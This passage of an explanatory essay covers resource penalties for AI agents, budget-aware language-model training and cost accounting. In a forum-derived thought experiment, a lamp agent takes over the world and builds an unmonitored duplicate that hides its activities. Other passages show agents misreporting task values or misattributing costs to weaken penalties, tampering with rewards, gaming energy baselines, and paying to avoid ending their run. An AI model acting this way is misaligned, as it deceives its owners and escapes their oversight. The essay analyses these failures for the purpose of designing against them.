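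The price settles at 2.236, the shadow price of a $500 cap. The program never uses V, only the record of spending.

But η has to suit the size of the rewards. At η = 0.005, each correction overshoots, and spending swings more and more widely, from $625 to $363, then $665, then $327. Raising V to 10,000 does more harm. With the table's other settings unchanged, the agent spends $6.25 million in the first round, then the price jumps to about 12,500 and spending drops to 16 cents. The price then falls by at most 1 per round, so it takes more than 12,000 rounds to return to near the right value, 224. A designer who knew that the rewards were 100 times larger would have started the price at 200 with η = 0.2, and spending would have followed the table exactly.

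Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or slow oscillation in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Their remedy adapts the controllers engineers use to hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. It still adds up past overuse, but it also raises the penalty in proportion to current overuse, and raises it further if use is increasing. In their tests, this removed most of the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) shows that both this rule and the original update have the form of special cases of a more general controller, which also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them.

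A fixed penalty can work as well as an adjustable one, or better. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared the two in a search for good designs within limits. The fixed penalty did clearly better on one test problem, planning a rover's route, and at least as well on the other. The paper attributes this to noise in early measurements, which affects the adjustable penalty.

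The update also works poorly for all-or-nothing purchases. Suppose a job is worth 100 units, only a $10,000 machine can do it, and the owner wants average spending of $5,000 per job. The agent always buys the machine if the penalty is below 0.01 units per dollar and never buys it if the penalty is higher. The update moves the penalty back and forth across 0.01, so the agent buys the machine for about half the jobs and average spending meets the owner's target. If the designer then stops the update and keeps the last penalty, the agent will again buy the machine either every time or never.

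Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is more general. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. No fixed weights on the two areas ensure this. If one area has the higher weight, the agent never visits the other, and if the weights are equal, nothing makes it divide its time evenly. They prove that, under some assumptions, an agent meets such requirements in the long run if the algorithm keeps updating the weights while the agent works. They therefore train the agent to act well under any weights and include the current weights in its input.

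In a real deployment, though, the early rounds cost money. The method suits an agent that does thousands of small jobs or can practise in a simulator. It doesn't help with a single large job, because the agent spends the resources before the penalty can be adjusted.

### What happened when researchers tuned penalties

Most tuning experiments penalise simulated damage or danger rather than spending, but the trade-off has the same form. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas. The researchers also recorded how much the agent disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward, with a typical disturbance adding about 4 to the side-effect score. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises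 an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve another goal, here a randomly generated one.

λ was increased gradually during training, because an agent that faces a severe penalty from the start may learn only to do nothing. This is the reverse of starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it, and it is acceptable only because damage in a game harms nobody. Each row of the table averages 15 training runs.

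| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a scale of 0.1, the penalty halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward. At 0.5 the agent lost more than half its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on this task, then used them on three others. The penalty removed 61% of the side effects in a version with randomly appearing cells, but only a quarter in a task about removing red cells.

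Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports wider sweeps of a side-effect penalty in the same game. In pattern removal, the coefficient made little difference until it reached about 0.35, when performance collapsed. Side effects fell only after that, so no setting gave both good performance and few side effects. In pattern creation, every trained agent had a negative combined score, worse than an agent that did nothing. In a navigation task, the agent did not learn to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones, whatever the coefficient. For tasks like these, a designer would not find a suitable coefficient however long they searched.

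Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained five simulated robots to walk or swim with an average motor torque of no more than 0.4. They tried fixed penalty coefficients from 0.00001 to 100 and found none that suited every robot. Tiny coefficients gave high scores for a four-legged robot, while 0.1 worked well for the swimmer. High coefficients usually reduced both torque and performance. But in some runs with high coefficients, torque fell and then rose again, because the method also bred new controllers from those with the highest reward, regardless of their torque.

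The largest study of this kind is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In 2,480 training runs, they tested 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight robot tasks and compared the best with two rules for adjusting the weight. They used Stooke and colleagues' rescaling throughout, so differences in units should have mattered little, but the best weight still depended heavily on the task and the constraint threshold.

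Tasks differ in how much reward an agent gains from each extra unit of cost. In a task where a robot moved in a circle, cutting the allowed cost below about 20 lost a great deal of reward, while raising it above 20 gained little. In another task, each extra unit of allowed cost added about the same reward throughout. A penalty per unit of cost that suits one task may therefore not suit the other, even when both have the same maximum reward.

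Neither adjustment rule performed consistently better, and the best fixed penalty weights often missed their targets. The fixed weight for the circle task led to an average of 4.75 against a limit of 25, and the one for a four-legged robot led to an average of 506 against a limit of 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, since individual runs can exceed a limit even when the average stays within it.

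Later work has found the same sensitivity. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose the fixed penalty that led to the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce reward. This was 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains chatbots for therapy, tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1 often made training unstable, so the usable range was narrow.

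### One price for many budgets

A penalty rate fitted to average spending can leave large overruns uncorrected. Suppose half of an agent's jobs have a budget of $100 and half have $900. If the agent spends $500 on every job, it meets the average budget exactly, so the multiplier update leaves the penalty rate unchanged even though the agent spent five times the budget on half the jobs. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that receive a different budget with each task. These agents can satisfy the pooled limit by exceeding tight budgets and underspending on generous ones. The paper's solution is to learn a separate penalty rate for each budget, which rises when the agent often exceeds that budget.

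Differences in value have the same effect even when the budgets are equal. Suppose the mapping agent makes three maps, with V equal to 1, 100 and 10,000, and a program adjusts a single price until average spending is $500 per map. The price settles at about 129. The agent then spends nearly all of the $1,500 on the third map, 15 cents on the second and almost nothing on the first. This is the best use of $1,500 if the values are right. But if each customer paid for a $500 map, two of them received far less than they paid for, even though average spending is still $500.

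Setting a separate price for each group of jobs requires enough jobs in each group to measure spending reliably. A designer with 1,000 jobs and 200 price groups has only five jobs per group, so one job with unusual spending can distort a group's price. Using fewer groups makes prices steadier, but each price then averages over a wider mix of jobs.

### When the agent supplies the values

A company with thousands of different tasks might let the agent estimate what each is worth. If the program sets λ = V/B from that estimate, an estimate that is too low loosens the agent's own penalty, whether the error is deliberate or honest. Suppose the agent's objective gives a task 10,000 units, but it reports 100. The penalty is then 0.2 units per dollar instead of 20, and the agent's highest acceptable cost rises from $500 to $50,000. If λ is fixed and the reward is based on the estimate, an estimate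 that is too high has the same effect. At λ = 0.01, reporting 10,000 for a task worth 100 raises the highest acceptable cost from $10,000 to $1 million.

If the same report sets both the reward and the price, and the budget doesn't depend on the report, any error in the report cancels out and the agent still pays at most $500. The report can then affect which tasks the agent takes on, but not how much it will spend on each. A simpler safeguard is to have someone else set the values before the agent sees the task.

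Separate prices also give the agent a reason to record costs under the wrong task. A $5,000 purchase for the task worth 10,000 has a penalty of 100,000 units at λ = 20. If the agent records it under the task worth 1, where λ is 0.002, the penalty is only 10. A payment system that labels each purchase with its task, without asking the agent, would prevent this. A single price for all tasks would also prevent it, since moving a cost between tasks would not change the penalty.

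*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a related kind of cheating, in which agents could tamper with their own reward instead of solving a task. With no penalty for tampering, only 1 of 20 agents learned to solve the task. Fixed penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 raised that to 3, 20 and 20, though at 0.1 seven agents still tampered at least once per attempt while also solving the task. Such penalties work only on tampering that the designer can detect. They also depend on the size of the rewards. The 0.01 penalty was just below the level at which tampering stopped being worthwhile. If all the rewards had been 100 times larger, that level would have been above 1, and none of the three penalties would have reached it.

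## What agents trained with resource penalties do

An agent that maximises u − λc compares each plan's value with its penalty before it acts, but a language model trained with such a penalty does not. During training, a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to act more often as it did in the high-scoring attempts. Once people start using the model, the penalty is no longer applied, and only the habits from training remain. A designer can therefore tell from the penalty which resource use the training rewards, but needs experiments to find out whether the trained model uses resources that way.

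### Learning to keep to a stated budget

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5 to work within budgets. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, the agent carries out errands by writing short programs. In BabyAI, it finds and moves objects on a grid. The agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing it.

Each AppWorld agent had a budget for one resource, either steps (a step is one program that the agent runs), calls to the apps, or tokens written. The BabyAI agents had a budget of turns. The prompt stated the total, and the agent saw what was left after every turn. Training used six budgets for each resource. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. Only about 1% of attempts by an agent trained without a penalty would have met the tightest budget.

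The study has two main measures. Success within budget is the share of attempts that complete the task without going over budget. Compliance is the share that end within budget when nothing outside the agent stops them, whether or not they complete the task.

The original models did badly on both measures, although they had the same budget information. With a budget of 36 steps, more than any used in training, the larger model completed 37% of errands within budget and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Training on success alone helped, but compliance stayed weak. Training with the better penalties improved both measures. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training, to harder errands with unfamiliar apps, and to 3,116 tasks from ASTRA, a separate test of personal assistants.

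Some of the savings came from doing more in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the penalised agents made about 1.9 app calls per step. With 32 steps they made 1.5 or 1.6, and the agent trained on success alone made about one at any budget. The prompt had advised all of them to do more in each step. In one BabyAI task with a budget of seven turns, an agent planned a route that it expected to take at most five turns, sent seven moves in a single turn, and finished in four turns. But a step budget doesn't penalise calls, so combining them wouldn't save money for an owner who pays for each call.

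The agents also used more resources on harder errands because those errands needed more work. The stakes were no higher, since a hard errand scored 1, the same as an easy one.

### Ten rewards compared

Lamb and colleagues trained agents with ten rewards that depend on the budget. Three of them treat the budget as a sharp line:

- Trunc (for truncation) stops the attempt at the budget and scores whatever the agent has achieved.
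- Gate lets the attempt continue, but scores it 0 if it goes over.
- Gate-Neg scores any attempt that goes over at −1.

Two of the penalties apply from the first unit of resource used. Linear-Cost subtracts 0.5 for each budget's worth of resource, up to a maximum of 1, so a success that uses exactly its budget scores 0.5. Sigmoid's penalty follows an S-shaped curve and is also 0.5 at the budget.

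Three more penalties depend only on the size of the overrun. Linear-Mag (for magnitude) subtracts an amount that rises linearly to 0.5 at twice the budget and stays there. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts an amount that approaches 1 without reaching it. Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success exponentially and leaves failures at 0.

The last two, Rate and Dual, use a learned penalty. Rate subtracts the same amount for an overrun of any size, and a program raises that amount for each budget that the agent exceeds in more than 5% of attempts. Dual combines a learned penalty of this kind with the penalty from Linear-Mag.

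The table shows the value each reward function assigns to an attempt that uses one and a half times its budget, with the learned penalty rates at their highest. The last column shows how far each function's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best function at each budget, in percentage points. These shortfalls are averaged over eight experiments, four for each model size.

| Reward | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Average shortfall |
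|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | (stopped) | (stopped) | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

Sigmoid-Gate was best or tied for best at 20.1% of budgets, more often than any other reward, while Dual was the most reliably close to the best. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but no reward produced perfect compliance everywhere.

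The small differences in the table may be noise, because most of the results come from a single training run per method. In one setting, the researchers trained three runs each with Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate. The Linear-Mag runs differed from each other by around ten points at medium budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate still generally did better than Linear-Mag, except at the loosest budgets.

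### Reading the rewards as prices

Since a success is worth 1, each penalty is on the same scale as the stake. Linear-Mag has the lowest penalty. A success scores at least 0.5 however far over budget the agent goes, and a failure within budget scores 0, so training always favours going over budget if that brings success. This is also true of Sigmoid-Gate, but its penalty is about twice as large for small overruns (0.10 against 0.05 for going 10% over). This larger penalty may explain much of the difference between them.

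The Rate penalty is capped at 1, the value of a success. At that cap, a success over budget scores 0, the same as a failure within budget. Lamb and colleagues chose the cap so that a success over budget would never score lower than that. Gate-Neg scores a success over budget at −1, which is less than a failure within budget, so the agent learns to fail within budget rather than succeed over it.

That is a good lesson for compliance, but it loses some successes that would have fitted the budget. Say an agent is close to its limit. If it gives up now, it scores 0. If it carries on, it has a 40% chance of finishing in time and a 60% chance of an overrun. Under Gate, carrying on has an expected score of

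0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

and under Gate-Neg

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

The Gate agent continues, while the Gate-Neg agent gives up and loses the 40% of cases in which it would have finished in time. Lamb and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that a strong penalty makes the agent hesitant near the limit. Gate-Neg also gives an agent that cannot succeed a reason to stop before the limit, which Gate does not, because under Gate a failure scores 0 whether or not the agent exceeds the limit.

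When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg exceeded the limit, they generally did so by comparatively little, though neither reward penalises a large overrun more than a small one. This seems at odds with the theory of step penalties, in which an agent that has already crossed the limit may as well keep spending. A likely reason is that both rewards also cancel the value of success beyond the limit. An agent making a map under a step penalty can still benefit from improving the map after crossing the limit, whereas an agent trained with Gate has nothing left to gain.

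### What a larger stake might do

Every task in the study was worth 1, so the experiments cannot show whether agents would exceed the budget for a larger reward, but the formulas show what training would favour. If a success were worth 10 with the penalties unchanged, a success over budget would score at least 9 under Rate, Dual, Linear-Cost, Linear-Mag and both Sigmoid rewards, while a failure within budget would still score 0 or less. The Rate penalty is capped at 1, which is just enough to cancel a success worth 1 but would cancel only a tenth of a success worth 10.

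Gate and Gate-Neg behave differently because they withhold the reward instead of subtracting from it. A success over budget scores 0 or −1 whether the task is worth 1 or a million, so no stake makes a certain overrun worthwhile. A larger stake can still buy risk under Gate-Neg. If an attempt worth V will either succeed in time, with probability p, or overrun, the agent does better to carry on than to give up when

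pV > 1 − p

which means p > 1/(V + 1). At a stake of 1 it needs a chance of success above 50%. At a stake of 10 it needs only 9%, and so accepts up to a 91% chance of an overrun.

A trained agent might not behave as these calculations predict when the stakes differ from those in training. If every training task was worth 1, the agent had no chance to learn what to do when a prompt describes a task as worth 10. It might ignore the figure, or it might use resources freely because people in its training text spend freely on important things.

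### How training can change the price

The λ a designer sets can also differ from the effective penalty weight the model learns from. Many language models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt relative to the group. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

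Take three successful attempts that cost 1, 2 and 3 units of resource, with success worth 1.

| Cost | Score at λ = 0.01 | Learning signal | Score at λ = 1 | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | +1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −1.22 | −2 | −1.22 |

One price is a hundred times the other, and the learning signals are identical. If every attempt in a group succeeds at a task worth V, the signal for an attempt of cost c is

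[(V − λc) − (V − λm)] / (λs) = (m − c)/s

where m is the group's average cost and s is the standard deviation of its costs. Both λ and V have dropped out. So the designer can't weaken the penalty by lowering λ, unless λ is zero, and can't make the agent more generous by raising the value of the task.

The size of λ matters again once a group contains a failure. If the middle attempt fails and λ = 0.01, the two successes have signals of +0.73 and +0.69, and the failure has −1.41. The gap between the two successes is now 0.04, down from 2.45 when all three attempts succeeded. A tiny penalty therefore gives the model a strong incentive to save resources on tasks it nearly always completes, but hardly any on tasks it often fails. As the model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, so the pressure to save resources grows even if λ stays the same.

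Lamb and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but does not divide, because dividing gives extra weight to groups whose scores are close together. In the table's example, the signals would then be +0.01, 0 and −0.01 at the lower penalty rate and +1, 0 and −1 at the higher one, so a higher rate produces larger signals. The value of success still cancels when every attempt succeeds, as it should, since the successful attempt with the smallest penalty is the best one at any stake.

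Subtracting the average can also remove a penalty. Early in training on a tight budget, every attempt in a group may fail and overrun. Suppose three attempts go over by 10%, 50% and 100%. Rate takes the same amount off each, so all three scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. Dual also takes off 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, which still favours the smallest overrun. This may partly explain why Dual's average shortfall was less than half of Rate's.

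The researchers also discarded some attempts with negative signals, so that such attempts made up at most a quarter of each training batch. Overruns tend to have negative signals, so this probably weakened the penalties somewhat for every reward in the comparison.

### Prices on tokens in DeepSeek and Kimi models

Companies now use rewards like these to train the models they sell. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4.1-Flash model to respond to an effort setting, a number from 1 to 100 in the prompt. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, training subtracts a penalty from the reward for each attempt:

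penalty = min(C, k × ℓ / L)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens the model uses, L is a reference length, and C is the largest penalty an attempt can receive. The penalty rate k falls exponentially as the effort setting rises. The program compares an attempt only with others that have the same prompt and effort setting, so a short low-effort answer is never compared with a long high-effort one.

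The penalty per token, k, falls exponentially with effort so that equal steps in effort add equal numbers of tokens. This works if the gain from each further token shrinks exponentially as the reasoning gets longer, because the best length then rises with the logarithm of 1/k, as in the earlier formula for spending. For instance, if the gain falls to 37% of its level with every 10,000 tokens, and ten points of effort halve k, each ten points add about 6,900 tokens.

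Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made the model write roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, and its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy with less than half the tokens, and the last step to 100 made agents' work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long with very little improvement.

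Whether the extra tokens are worth their cost depends on the problem. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average answer grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and the success rate rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. By the payment rule, those 57,000 tokens are worth buying if a right answer is worth more than

57,000 / 0.403 ≈ 141,000

times the price of a token. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the model already answered well, the same change in effort added only 1.3 percentage points.

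These figures show how resource use changes with the penalty rate when the value of success is held constant. An agent that maximises u − λc would also use more resources if the stake rose, but this model might not. It learned to connect longer reasoning with a number in the prompt, and the training formula contains nothing about how important the question is. The user judges the stake and raises the effort level when a mistake would be serious.

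The penalty stops deterring further token use once it reaches its maximum, C. Suppose success is worth 1, C is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The penalty reaches its maximum at 5,000 tokens, and further tokens add nothing to it. A problem that takes 50,000 tokens would have a penalty of 5 if there were no maximum, and training would discourage the attempt. Because the penalty is limited to 0.5, solving the problem still gains 0.5. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges that tokens past this point add no penalty, and its calculation of the best length applies only to lengths below it.

 

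DeepSeek also trained the model to lead teams of agents, with a penalty on time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* measures time along the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. Ten agents working side by side for an hour therefore count as one hour, so the penalty gives the lead agent no reason to limit their number. An owner who pays for every token would need a second penalty on the total number of tokens. On ProgramBench, a programming test, teams given eight hours scored 30.0%, against 20.4% for single agents.

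Other companies set their penalties in similar ways. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a per-token penalty that depends on an effort level between 0 and 1. For its earlier V4 model, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each effort level, each with its own length penalty, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

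Moonshot also trained Kimi K3 at several levels of effort, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Developers can choose low, high or max effort in its API, and max is the default. Lamb and colleagues report that Moonshot trained an expert for each level with a step-shaped reward, then combined the experts. Lamb and colleagues based Gate-Neg on that reward and Linear-Cost on DeepSeek's.

Step and linear penalties train models to behave differently below the token limit. With a step penalty at 10,000 tokens, a model that could answer an easy question in 2,000 tokens is not penalised for using 9,000. A linear penalty increases with each of the extra 7,000 tokens, so the model learns to answer easy questions briefly even when its budget is large.

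## Counting costs when the agent can earn money

An agent with a bank account can earn money as well as spend it, so the designer has to decide whether income cancels spending. One reader illustrated the difficulty with a street lamp that plays the stock market. The lamp tries to minimize G, its penalty on resources. It makes itself more intelligent, earns a lot of money by trading, and buys a generator, which reduces the cost of its thinking to zero. Then it takes over the world so that nobody can interfere with the generator.

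The engineer who had proposed the lamp replied that "resources used" meant everything used toward the goal, whoever paid for it, and not just electricity from the city's company. Money from the stock market would count as soon as the lamp spent it. The lamp would therefore buy a generator only if the improvement in lighting outweighed the penalty for the purchase.

The reader found this plausible, provided the accounts covered every resource used in connection with the lighting, including any used by copies of the lamp. If the lamp monitored its resource use internally, it could build a duplicate without the monitor, and the duplicate could hide its activities from the original.

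### Gross and net cost

Suppose an agent buys goods for $100 and sells them for $130. Its gross cost, which counts everything it spends, is $100. Its net cost, which subtracts what it earns, is −$30. If the trade does nothing for the agent's task and λ = 1, the trade changes the agent's utility by

gross: −1 × 100 = −100

net: −1 × (100 − 130) = +30

The agent declines the trade under gross accounting, but under net accounting the penalty becomes a reward for trading, and the agent gains another 30 units each time it repeats the trade. A designer who raises λ to restrain spending therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to trade. At λ = 20, each trade gains 600 units.

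Bounding the task's utility doesn't help either. At the λ of 0.002 that gave the $500 limit, a profit of $1 million adds 2,000 units of utility, so the agent will neglect a job worth at most 1 unit to pursue that profit.

The designer could stop the penalty from going below zero:

λ × max(0, spending − earnings)

Profit then has no value of its own, but it still offsets spending. An agent that makes a $30 profit on each trade can make 334 trades and buy a $10,000 machine with no penalty, even if the machine hardly improves its chance of success.

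Gross accounting avoids this but can overstate what the owner loses. Suppose the household agent buys a dishwasher part from each of two dealers for $45 in total, then returns one for a $20 refund. The owner is $25 poorer, but the gross cost is still $45, so the agent has no reason to return the part. A sensible compromise is to deduct a refund from the purchase it reverses, up to the original price, and to ignore all other income.

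Under gross accounting, each dollar spent carries the same penalty however much the agent earns. But earnings remove the limit that an empty account used to impose. Suppose a task is worth 10,000 units, λ is 1, and only a $5,000 machine can do the job. The agent would pay up to $10,000, but the owner has put only $200 in its account. To raise the other $4,800 by trading, it needs 160 trades, and its gross cost comes to

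160 × $100 + $5,000 = $21,000

which is more than it will pay. If it can instead earn the $4,800 by writing software for customers, using $100 of computing, its gross cost is $5,100 and it buys the machine. An owner who relies on a small balance to limit spending should therefore have the agent's income paid into an account that the agent can't use.

### Penalties on energy

Penalties in physical units have the same fault. In another forum exchange, someone suggested penalising an AI for additional energy consumption. The reply discussed entropy, which rises as usable energy is lost, and objected that a penalty strong enough to stop the AI from doing harm would also stop it from doing anything except rushing to turn off the stars. Stars use up far more energy than the AI does, so turning them off would reduce the total much more than cutting the AI's own use.

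A household agent could also gain more by switching off the heating than by doing its job. Suppose it loses 1 unit for every kilowatt-hour on the household's electricity meter. Its job is worth 4 units and takes 1 kilowatt-hour, so doing the job gains 3 units. The heating uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, so switching it off for a day gains 30 units.

The designer can penalize only use above a baseline, which is what the household would have used if the agent had done nothing, and give no bonus for using less. The agent then gains nothing by switching off the heating alone. But it can run 20 kilowatt-hours of computing and switch off the heating for 16 hours, which leaves the meter exactly at the baseline. A net cost that can't go below zero has the same loophole. The forum reply called such savings "entropy offsets" and pointed out that the universe supplies plenty of them, because it produces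 entropy all the time.

Doing nothing is also hard to define. If the agent controls the heating, doing nothing could mean leaving it on or letting it go off, and these two baselines differ by 30 kilowatt-hours a day. Either baseline is an estimate of how much energy would have been used. If the agent makes the estimate, a high figure lets it use extra energy without a penalty.

The reply's author considered counting only the entropy that was the AI's fault and excusing anything that would have happened anyway, but expected such patches to fail because the AI would in effect be searching for whatever the designer had forgotten to patch. A separate meter on the agent's own computer removes both the offsets and the baseline, but it misses any work the agent sends to someone else's machine. It also doesn't address the objection the author considered fatal, that many plans produce little extra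 entropy and still rearrange everything people care about.

### Budgets that refill

An agent's job can include earning money, as when it runs a shop. The theory of such agents grew out of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) introduced a version with budgets that can refill. Each action brings a reward between 0 and 1 and raises or lowers the balance of each resource by up to 1 unit. If any balance is below 1, the agent must wait, which earns no reward but lets the balances recover.

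Suppose there is one resource, and the best plan mixes an action that usually adds to it with one that usually uses it up. Kumar and Kleinberg have the agent compare its balance with a threshold,

c × ln(rounds left)

where c is a constant. Below the threshold it takes the action that earns, and above it the action that spends. With c = 10, the threshold is about 69 units when 1,000 rounds remain and 23 when ten remain. A high threshold early on makes it unlikely that the agent will run out, and the later fall keeps it from finishing with a pile of unspent money. They prove that if the agent knows the odds, its expected reward falls short of a theoretical maximum by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

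Prices can produce similar behaviour. In the method of Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*, the agent tries to maximise

reward + λ × (ρ − c)

where ρ is the budget for each round and c is negative when an action brings resources in. This is net accounting, since each unit earned adds λ. But λ changes as the agent works, much as in the multiplier update, and ideally falls to zero once the agent is gaining resources. At a price of zero, further profit adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to go on trading for its own sake. With a fixed λ, the reward for profit would never end.

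Bernasconi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the rewards and costs. Over a long run, the agent gets at least about

(ρ + β) / (1 + β)

of what the best single action would earn with no budget at all. Here β is the amount that waiting restores in each round. With ρ = 0.2, the share is 20% if waiting restores nothing and 47% if it restores half a unit.

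Income can also push the price down too far, as Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, warn. Take the agent that makes maps on a budget of $500 a round, with a price that has settled at 2.236 and η = 0.002. If it earns $1,000 more than it spends in one round, the multiplier update changes the price by

0.002 × (−1,000 − 500) = −3

so the price drops to zero. In the next round the agent spends everything in its account, because each extra dollar still improves the map a little.

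When an agent has several resources, a gain in one can hide a shortage of another. Suppose an action uses 0.9 units of computing time and brings in 1 unit of money, and both have a price of 1. The total penalty is −0.1, so the action looks better than one that uses no resources, even when the computing time has almost run out. Chiefari and colleagues designed a method that keeps the prices within bounds when costs are negative. The method also never exceeds the budget, but this relies on a separate check that every balance is at least 1 before the agent acts.

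### Agents that stop when the money runs out

An agent can't always wait for its balance to recover, because an agent with no money may have no way to earn more. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies agents whose run ends permanently in "ruin" when their balance reaches zero. Suppose an agent has $3 and makes $1 bets that it wins 60% of the time. It has a 6.4% chance of losing its first three bets, and about a 30% chance of eventual ruin. With $20, its chance of ruin is only about 0.03%. An agent with little money therefore can't use its early rounds to try everything, as agents in ordinary bandit problems do. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee that its average shortfall per round shrinks to zero over time in every such problem.

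Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, asked how the threat of running out of resources changes the choices of an agent that maximises its expected total. In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, or give a moderate or very detailed answer. An assistant with a budget of 10 can't lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

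| Action | Possible results | Expected value | Expected value to the agent with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | **7** | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | **9** |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it doesn't bear most of the possible loss.

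With many rounds left, the assistant is cautious at the same low budget. The moderate answer gains about 7 units a round, so 200 more rounds would yield about 1,400. At a budget of 10, a moderate answer has a 10% chance of ending the conversation, an expected loss of about 140. Asking for detail eleven times gives up only about 66 units and raises the budget to 21, enough to survive one bad moderate answer. In the calculations of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once the number of rounds left passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. They also prove that with a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, as it would if it couldn't be ruined.

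Both kinds of behaviour can conflict with the owner's interest. In the last round, the moderate answer is better than the very detailed one if the owner has to bear the full loss of 100. A trading agent with $10 left could run up a $100 debt that its owner has to pay. An agent that plans only a few rounds ahead may also gamble with a balance that the owner hoped would last for years.

A larger penalty on the bad outcome doesn't help. If the designer changes −100 to −1,000, an agent with a budget of 10 still counts it as −10. The designer can instead reward a result that only the safe action produces. In this example, adding more than 8 units to the neutral result makes asking for detail the best choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this approach may be impossible if every action can lead to the bad outcome. Where the accounts allow it, the designer can address the problem more directly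 by subtracting the whole debt from the agent's objective, even though its run has ended.

The risk of ruin also raises the stakes of any single decision. If an agent expects to earn 1,400 units over the rest of its run, avoiding an early end is worth up to 1,400 units to it. At λ = 1, it would pay up to $1,400 to avoid that end, even if its current job is worth only 10 units.

An agent that pays for its own running can continue indefinitely only if it breaks even. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as

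expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

where everything covers the same period. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day on average and spends $16 on running its model, $4 on tools, $5 on servers, $1 on fees and $2 on attempts that fail. Its costs come to $28, so it breaks even with $2 to spare, though a bad week can still ruin it if it has little in reserve. Break-even is also the point at which a penalty on net cost falls to zero.

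### Profits in simulated businesses

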